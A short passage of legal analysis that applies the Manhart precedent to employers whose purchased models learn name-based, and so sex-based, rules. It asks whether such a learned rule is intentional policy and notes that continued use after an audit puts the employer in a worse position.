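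The employer in *Manhart* wrote its rule down, but an employer that buys a model may not know that the model's output depends on names. No court appears to have decided whether a rule that a model learned without anyone's knowledge is the employer's own intentional policy. An employer that keeps using the model after an audit reveals the rule is in a much worse position, because it is knowingly treating people differently by sex.
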